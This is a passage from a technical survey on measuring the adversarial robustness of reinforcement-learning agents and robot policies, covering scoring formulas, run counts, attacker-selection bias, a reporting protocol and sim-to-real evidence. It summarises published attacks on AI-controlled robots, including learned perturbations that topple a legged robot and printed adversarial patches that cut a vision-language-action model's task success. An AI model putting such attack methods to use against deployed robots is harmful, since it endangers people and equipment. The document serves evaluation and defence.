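Degradation and normalized return can both rank an agent above one that earns more return with and without an attack. On HalfCheetah, the agent that Andam and colleagues trained with the Radial method had a clean return of 4,054 and lost 26 points under the strongest attack. Their RaC-SA agent had a clean return of 4,983 and lost 181. The Radial agent kept 99.4% of its return and the RaC-SA agent 96.4%, but the RaC-SA agent scored 929 points higher without an attack and 774 higher under the strongest one. The rankings on 2D-Navigation reversed in the same way.

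Negative returns make the ratio meaningless. The MAML agent on 2D-Navigation fell from −12.18 to −50.2, so $A/C$ is 4.1, as if the attack had quadrupled its performance. A better formula uses two reference returns that are the same for every agent:

$$\frac{A - F}{R - F}$$

$F$ is the return of an agent that ignores its readings, and $R$ is the clean return of a good reference agent. If standing still scores −38 on 2D-Navigation and $R$ is the MAML agent's own clean return, the MAML agent's normalized score is −0.47.

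The reference agent has to be good on every task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) found that dividing scores by those of a PPO baseline made the average across 16 games depend heavily on a few of them. It recommends using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. In robustness tests, the problem is worse if each agent's own clean return is the reference. RoAd-RL's weak PPO lander scored above 1 under every attack because it was measured against its own clean return.

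The area under the curve is convenient when nobody knows how large the errors will be, but it can hide a collapse. Suppose two agents have these returns (invented for the example):

| Budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Average under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 833 |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | 550 | 775 |

Agent A has the higher score but is useless at 0.15. The spacing of the budgets also affects the estimate. RoAd-RL's budgets are widely spaced at the top of the range, so the two largest budgets account for 65% of the area if straight lines join the measured points. Plotting the whole curve avoids both problems.

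An agent that scores 5,000 in 95% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean score of 4,750. An agent that always scores 4,700 has a slightly lower mean, but it still averages 4,700 in its worst 5% of episodes, while the first agent averages zero. This average over the worst episodes is the *conditional value at risk*, one of the metrics in RoAd-RL. Estimating it requires many episodes, since the worst 5% of 40 episodes is only two.

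When Andam and colleagues tested walkers under SA-RL, the RaC-Radial agent averaged a return of 4,845, with a standard deviation of 1,791. An agent that combined WocaR-RL with a penalty on action changes averaged 4,470, with a standard deviation of only 181. The RaC-Radial agent probably had many more bad episodes, which matters if a fall would break the robot.

The minimum across attackers comes closest to the worst-case return, but it depends on whether the averaging or the minimising is done first. If attacker X cuts the return to 200 on forward-running tasks and 900 on backward ones, and attacker Y does the reverse, each averages 550. An attacker who knows the task would use the stronger of the two each time and hold the agent to 200. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the strongest attack on each image before averaging. For agents, each attacker's returns should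 be averaged within a task before the minimum is taken for that task, because a minimum over single episodes would pick out bad luck as well as strong attacks.

### How many runs

A test of meta-trained agents has several sources of chance. Two training runs of the same method can produce different agents. Some tasks are harder than others, some adaptation runs collect better experience, and episodes vary even with the same adapted policy. Suppose a tester trains $S$ agents with one method, tests each on the same $T$ tasks, adapts $M$ times per task and scores each adapted agent on $E$ episodes. If the sources are independent, the standard error of the average return is

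$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adapt}}}{STM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{STME}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. Take 5 agents, 20 tasks, 2 adaptation runs and 5 episodes, or 1,000 episodes in all, with invented standard deviations of 500, 400, 600 and 1,000. The standard error is 247. A tester who treated the 1,000 episodes as independent would report 42.

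Training more agents lowers the standard error much more than running more episodes does. Running four times as many episodes lowers it only from 247 to 245, while training ten agents instead of five lowers it to 185. With only one trained agent per method, no number of episodes can show whether the method or a lucky training run produced the result.

Some of this variation cancels if every method faces the same tasks, because an unusually hard task lowers the returns of both methods being compared. The tester can then compare returns task by task.

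Agarwal and colleagues measured how unreliable small samples are when there are no attacks. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from those runs. In published results based on 5 to 20 runs, a probably inferior algorithm had sometimes scored higher. Even with 50 runs, the median score across games was still substantially uncertain.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap. For each task, the tester randomly draws as many runs as the original data contains, with replacement, and then computes the average over all tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. In the paper's tests, this worked well with about ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. For a meta-trained agent that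 faces every task, the tester should draw whole training runs, so that all the results from one agent stay together.

They also recommend the interquartile mean. With 10 runs on each of 4 tasks, it averages the middle 20 of the 40 scores. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the average, and detecting an improvement usually takes fewer runs than with the median.

In robustness tests, the scores that the interquartile mean discards may be the important ones. If one training run in five produces a fragile agent, the interquartile mean over runs can leave out the fragile agents, just as Andam and colleagues' average over single episodes can leave out falls. Agarwal and colleagues first took the ordinary mean of 100 episodes to get each score, so bad episodes still counted. A robustness report can use the interquartile mean to compare methods, but it should also give the ordinary mean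 and the tail average.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another useful figure, the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another on the same task. For one published improvement they examined, this probability was only 40 to 50%.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Testing many attackers and reporting the lowest return biases the result downward. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong, and each estimate of the victim's return has a standard error of 50 (for example, from 400 episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate falls on average 2.5 standard errors, or about 125 points, below the true value.

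| Equally strong attackers | Average error of the lowest estimate, in standard errors | With a standard error of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | −77 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −125 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −162 |

Using the lowest estimate makes agents look less robust than they are, by different amounts. If a second agent has the same true return but its returns vary less between episodes, giving a standard error of 10, its lowest estimate is only 25 points too low. It would appear 100 points better than the first agent. An agent tested against more attackers than its rivals is also at a disadvantage.

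The tester can correct the bias from selecting the strongest attacker by picking it on one set of episodes, running it again on new episodes, and reporting only the second result. With a meta-trained agent, the new episodes should follow new adaptation runs, because otherwise the same lucky or unlucky adaptations would affect both results. If the second result is 2,000 with a standard error of 50, the tester can be 95% confident that the true return under this attacker, and hence the worst-case return, is below about 2,082.

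The bias was probably modest in the 2,328-attacker study. PA-AD lowered the RaC-Radial walker's return to 4,644, with a standard deviation of 1,333 over 1,000 episodes, so the standard error was about 42. If all 1,296 PA-AD attackers had been equally strong, the lowest estimate would have been about 140 points too low. The error would have been smaller if a few attackers had been clearly stronger than the rest.

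Choosing the best result causes the opposite error when researchers select agents. The algorithm CURL appeared to outperform an older one, DER, because its score was based on maximum results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL's published result. If researchers choose an agent because it survived a set of attackers, they should test it against newly trained attackers before publishing its score.

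### A reporting protocol

1. State the threat model: which readings the attacker can change, whether rewards are included, the phase, the norm, the units, $\varepsilon$ and the attacker's access to the agent.
2. Test several budgets, including zero, and give evidence that the task is still solvable at the largest.
3. Run the four combinations of clean and perturbed adaptation and scoring on the same tasks for every agent.
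4. At each budget, include random-sign noise, a constant offset, PGD with restarts, and learned attackers trained against each frozen agent with its defences on.
5. Give every agent the same number of attackers and the same tuning effort. Report all settings, the result of doubling the attack's compute, and the result on a fragile agent.
6. Select the strongest attack on one set of episodes and report its return on fresh ones.
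7. Report clean and attacked returns in raw units, next to the return of an agent that ignores its readings. Add the curve over budgets and a tail average.
8. State the numbers of training runs, tasks, adaptation runs, attackers and episodes, and compute intervals by resampling whole training runs.
9. Release the agents, the attackers, the code and the return of every episode. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, researchers who re-examined a group of defences published in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

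## What measured degradation says about real-world robustness

A test that follows this protocol measures how much return an agent loses under particular perturbations, usually in a simulator. An extra premise is needed for each of the broader conclusions people often want to draw: that the agent is safe from attack, that it will fail in use, that it is more robust than another agent, or that a training method will protect it from bad sensors. Most of the physical evidence comes from walking robots and robot arms with fixed weights, so it is weak evidence about agents that are still adapting to a new task.

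### "It withstands noise, so it is safe from attack"

Random sampling can miss sequences of errors that do serious harm, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* with a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while horizontal forces of up to 100 newtons per axis pushed its body. They used four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and short impacts. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same range of forces made the robot fall every time.

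People did little better than random pushes. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a robot running the same controller, using joysticks to push it and change its steering commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and only three succeeded. Against those three, the robot stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker needed 1.4 seconds, even though it could act only five times a second and did not receive the joint readings.

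These attacks changed the forces on the robot, but false readings can have the same effect. The ordinary HalfCheetah agent coped with uniform noise in its readings but ran backwards when a learned attacker falsified them.

Tolerance to noise still has some value. Shi and colleagues trained one controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons and another without them. The controller trained with pushes withstood stronger learned attacks, but an attacker limited to the same 100 newtons made it fail.

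Inferring real-world robustness from measured degradation is more reasonable if the attacker can only add one constant offset to one sensor, because a tester can then try nearly every offset.

### "A learned attacker defeats it, so it will fail in use"

For this to be true, the attack has to work outside the simulator, and something in the real world has to produce similar perturbations.

Shi and colleagues tested the first condition on a physical ANYmal. Its controller came from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. The attacker could shift the robot's estimated roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3° and send it velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second. The researchers limited how fast the attack could change, so an error took at least 0.4 seconds to move from −3° to 3°.

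The attack made the robot fall in simulation and made the physical robot lose its balance on flat ground, though the experimenters stopped the run before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the attack failed in both settings. The simulator therefore predicted both outcomes on the physical robot. However, the experimenters scaled down an existing attack instead of training a new one for the smaller budget, so the smallest error that can make the robot fall could be below 2°.

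The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Motion-capture measurements showed that the robot's own orientation estimates were wrong by almost 3° at times, even on flat indoor ground, so errors as large as the attacker's do occur. But the attack also depended on timing and on a harmful sequence of commands. In simulation, within the limits set for the attack, the robot did not fall from orientation errors, commands or forces on the feet alone, but it did fall when any two of them were combined.

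Sensor faults aren't timed to do the most harm, and Shi and colleagues note that this controller rarely fails in the field. The attack shows that errors of a normal size can make the robot fall, but not how often they will. To estimate that, a tester would need to know how often real errors and commands combine in this way.

A successful attack also does not show that a learned controller is worse than the alternatives. In simulation, the same method toppled another four-legged robot that used model-predictive control, which plans each movement with an explicit physical model.

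### Attackers with a printed patch

An attacker can cause a failure deliberately instead of waiting for an unlucky combination of errors. Some of the best physical evidence for this comes from attacks on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attacker prints a pattern, called an adversarial patch, and places it in the camera's view.

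*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a patch 18 centimetres square against a physical robot arm controlled by the model OpenVLA-7B. Each of two tasks had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The margin of error on each drop is about 15 points, so both are far too large to be due to chance.

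Any unfamiliar object in view can disturb such a model, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with the patch's pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) controls for this in simulation. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 100% with a patch optimised using the model's weights. In the paper's physical demonstration, a robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the experimenters removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

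Results labelled "physical" in this literature may come from a simulator. In the main table of *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch in the "physical" setting lowers one model's average success from 98.25% to 40.25%. The label means that the attackers designed the patch on a model trained with real-world data, but they measured its effect in a simulator. A patch designed on a model trained in simulation was much more effective there, lowering success to 5.75%. These figures show how well a patch transfers from one model to another, not whether it works on a real robot.

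### What a per-step observation budget leaves out

An agent's robustness to a patch is weak evidence of its robustness to an attack with a small per-step budget, and vice versa. A patch can change some pixels from black to white, far beyond the small $\varepsilon$ of the usual observation budget, but it leaves most of the image unchanged and stays the same from frame to frame. The small-budget attack can change every pixel slightly and use a new pattern in every frame, but it needs access to the robot's data while the robot is running.

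Ordinary faults can also fall outside the budget. Suppose the HalfCheetah agent receives its readings one step late, a delay of 0.05 seconds. If a joint is turning at 10 radians per second, its angle reading will be wrong by 0.5 radians. In the earlier normalized-units example, a budget of 0.15 allowed an error of only 0.075 radians on a thigh angle, so no attack within that budget could reproduce the delay. A delay is more predictable than an attack, though, so an agent with memory could learn to correct for it.

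*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes delayed actions, which disturb a feedback loop much as delayed readings do. Seven vision-language-action models kept on average 48% of their clean success rate when actions arrived late, compared with 70% when some actions were lost and 70% when the objects' physical behaviour changed. The gap depends partly on how severe the benchmark's designers made each fault, but delay deserves its own test.

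A sensor that drops out may report zero or repeat its last value, which can put one reading far outside $\varepsilon$ while all the others are correct. A small constant bias stays within the budget, but an $L_\infty$ limit treats each reading separately, and a camera knocked out of place shifts everything in its image together. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that robot policies in simulation were highly sensitive to displacement of the wrist camera. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can also combine readings in ways that no single fault would, such as showing that a leg is moving while its angle stays the same.

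An observation budget also leaves out changes in friction or mass, which affect the robot's motion instead of its readings. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) turn false readings into real disturbances. They use a critic's gradient to find a harmful observation, then move the simulator to a state that would produce it. If the observation is a tilt of 5°, the robot actually tilts by 5° and has to recover.

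In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that protection against one kind of fault may not extend to others. They tested nine vision-language-action models on 11 kinds of simulated hardware change, including camera position, calibration, motor strength, control rate and worn gripper pads, with 500 episodes per condition. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the camera images unchanged.

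Several faults can also occur together, as they did in the attack on ANYmal, and tests of one fault at a time can't show how faults interact. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) sets out a protocol that changes the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motors and instruction all at once. Every policy gets the same starting states and the same set of perturbations.

### "A degrades less than B, so A is more robust"

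The choice of score can reverse this comparison, as the HalfCheetah and 2D-Navigation results showed. *LIBERO-MOR* has another example. (UniVLA's figures are the lowest clean and perturbed success rates in the benchmark.)

| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 35.7 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 |

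CogACT and AVA-VLA succeed at nearly the same rate without perturbations, so CogACT's smaller drop in success is good evidence that it copes better with these perturbations. UniVLA's success rate also drops less than AVA-VLA's, but it is lower both with and without perturbations.

The comparison also assumes that the perturbation reaches both agents. One policy considered for *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* received a task number instead of a written instruction, so rewording the instruction could not affect it. The main comparison excludes this policy because it would have faced five perturbations while the others faced six.

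A similar problem can arise when an agent ignores the input that the tester changes. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh et al., 2026) tested an imitation-learning method called ACT and the vision-language-action model π0.5 on simulated robot-arm tasks. Changes to the instruction hardly affected ACT, but it handled visual changes worse than π0.5 did. One of the language tests replaced the instruction with one for a different task. A policy that still completes the original task looks robust in the results, but a user would say it had ignored the instruction.

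Even a fair comparison covers only the perturbations in the test. If agent A resists noise and agent B resists delay, their ranking by average score depends on how many tests of each kind the tester included. To judge which agent is more robust for a particular use, the tester has to weight each perturbation by how often it occurs in that use and how much harm it does.

### Do rankings carry over from simulation to physical robots?

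If the comparison was run in a simulator, we also have to assume that the agent that lost less performance there would lose less on a real robot. Most evidence on this concerns overall success rather than how much performance drops under perturbation.

*RoboLab* compares simulated success rates with RoboArena's ratings, which are based on policies' results on physical robots. Both put four policies in the same order, but a random order would match one time in 24. The linear correlation was 0.68, which is weak evidence with four points, although the relation need not be linear.

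*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports stronger agreement on picking up objects. Its simulated results had a linear correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena. Opening and closing tasks had fewer physical trials, and their correlations were positive but less certain.

High correlations of this kind do not show that the simulator predicts degradation. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 70% of the time without perturbations, in simulation and on a robot. Under a perturbation, they fall to 70% and 60% in simulation, but to 65% and 35% on the robot. The first policy is better in all four comparisons, so ranking the policies by overall success gives the same order in simulation and on the robot. But the first policy loses more than the second in simulation (20 points against 10) and less on the robot (25 against 35).

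*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes that researchers systematically increase task complexity and perturbations and measure how well simulated and real performance agree. *Colosseum V2* comes closer to testing this agreement. Morgan and colleagues evaluated policies in simulation and on physical hardware, and report a strong correlation between the two and similar generalisation trends. Their simulated perturbations are mostly changes in appearance, wording, object size and starting position, so the result supports using a simulator for changes like these. It is weaker support for simulated tests of delay, sensor faults or attacks chosen at every step.

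Small samples make degradation especially hard to measure on hardware. If a policy succeeds about half the time, running 20 trials with a perturbation and 20 without estimates the drop in success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With 500 simulated episodes in each condition, the standard error is about 3 points. A 10-point difference between two agents may therefore be clear in simulation but impossible to confirm on a robot without hundreds of trials.

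### "Adversarial training will help with ordinary sensor error"

Adversarial training teaches an agent to tolerate small, deliberately harmful errors. It helps with ordinary errors only if they are similar enough to the ones used in training and the training doesn't make the agent much worse at its task.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this on Atari agents. An ordinary double DQN agent was compared with agents from two robust training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The test altered every frame by changing brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting the image, changing its perspective, or adding compression artifacts. The changes were small: on the game BankHeist, for example, the rotation was 1.4° and the shift one pixel in each direction. The score was the *impact*

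$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is the game's minimum score. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that the agent has fallen to the minimum. Each result came from ten runs.

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones, but the table of results doesn't show this. It covers two games, three kinds of agent and six image changes, and 32 of the 36 impacts are above 0.95. Agents collapsed in almost every test, so most of the table doesn't show which kind is more robust. The four lower impacts all belong to adversarially trained agents. On BankHeist, for example, blurring had an impact of 0.003 on the adversarially trained SA-DDQN agent and 0.983 on the ordinary one.

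The better evidence for Korkmaz's conclusion comes from plots that vary the size of the change. Brightness increases between 3.1 and 20 had an impact near 1 on the adversarially trained agent but almost none on the ordinary agent. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, these increases are about 1 to 8% of the range. The table and plots suggest that adversarial training made agents more tolerant of some image errors and less tolerant of others.

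Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mainly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves agents vulnerable to broader changes, such as shifts in brightness. This would also fit the blur result, since an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail should lose little when blurring removes it.

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) found that training for robustness greatly reduced the performance of a physical robot that followed a person. Its controllers learned from labelled examples instead of rewards. One network chose the robot's movements from laser distance readings. The researchers trained one version of this network normally and three with a guarantee that they would not drive forward when an object was within 20 centimetres, under increasingly strict definitions of an obstacle. The normally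 trained version completed all seven test scenarios, and the other three completed five, four and none. But an attacker could make the normally trained version drive towards a large object only 10 centimetres away.

A second network recognised the person's hand gestures. After ordinary training, it wrongly started or stopped the robot twice. The count was also two after adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 1 (on a scale of 0 to 255), but it was 18 after adversarial training with changes of up to 2.

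*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study of 456 models, suggests that how much adversarial training harms real-world performance depends on the model. In a driving simulator, adversarial training made networks trained on summer and winter images drive worse in autumn and at night, and none of the adversarially trained networks could handle those conditions. Results were better in gesture recognition, where the largest vision transformer scored 85.9% on newly collected images after ordinary training and 88.9% after a more advanced form of adversarial training, a difference within the variation between runs. Its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The best ordinarily trained network, a smaller transformer, scored 94.1% on the new images but only 0.8% under attack.

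Adversarial training also helped the physical ANYmal. Shi and colleagues continued training its controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attacker 5% of the time. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one reacted more robustly. The average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on each of four simulated terrains.

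The attacks had realistic limits on their size and speed, and the controller still trained mostly under ordinary random disturbances. Shi and colleagues warn that using the attacker too often can make the robot overcautious. These choices may explain why their results are better than those of Lechner and colleagues, but the robots, tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

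### How realistic should the worst case be?

One argument for worst-case testing is that a noise test depends on someone's guess about which errors will occur. If the guess is wrong, training and testing can miss the same errors. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot trained on random pushes only from roughly the front and back. More pushes of that kind would not have revealed a weakness to pushes from either side. A learned attacker found that the robot was vulnerable to pushes from one side, and after they retrained it against this attack, a second attacker found the same weakness on the other side.

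A worst-case test also gives different laboratories a common standard, because they can agree on an attack budget without agreeing on the probability of every error. The result still depends on other choices, including the attacker's reward. When the attacker's reward was the negative of the four-legged robot's, the robot followed commands badly and strained its motors but did not fall. The attacker toppled the robot when it was rewarded directly for making it fall, tilt and shake. The attack that lowers return the most may therefore not cause the failure that people care about most.

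Critics object that the usual attacker is implausibly powerful. Korkmaz notes that the attacker may need to know how the agent was trained, access the agent's perception system, and compute and insert new perturbations in real time. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that agents trained to maximise their worst-case value are often too conservative and do worse when nobody is attacking. Methods based on game theory can have the same problem if they assume an attacker is always present.

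Training an agent to resist attacks can greatly reduce its return when there is no attack. In the 2021 HalfCheetah results, SA-PPO has a higher average return than the ordinary PPO agent only if the learned attacker is present in more than about 49% of episodes. Newer training methods sacrifice less return. For the RaC-SA agent of Andam and colleagues, the break-even point against the same PPO agent is about 28%, assuming that the two studies' returns are comparable. Average return is the wrong measure, though, if a single fall would destroy the robot or injure someone.

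One compromise is to limit the attacker to plausible errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, attackers without a smoothness penalty tended to switch abruptly between the largest positive and negative errors. Real orientation errors change more gradually, so the researchers penalised abrupt changes and set the limits from field experience. They also propose measuring robustness by the smallest perturbation range that causes a fall. An engineer can compare this range with the sensor's measured errors more easily than a loss of 600 points of return. But every added restriction rules out some failures, so a tester worried about deliberate attacks should run the unrestricted attacker too.

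Realism is a particular problem for agents that adapt. Belaire and colleagues describe a defence that adjusts which policy it uses over 800 episodes against the attacker, and object that a self-driving car can't learn from repeated crashes. Attacks on the adaptation phase can be just as demanding. In Finn and colleagues' cheetah problem, an attacker who chose a new perturbation at every step would have to alter 4,000 observations before scoring began. A badly calibrated sensor could give false readings throughout the same period without any attacker, so a constant offset during adaptation is one of the more realistic tests of a meta-trained agent.
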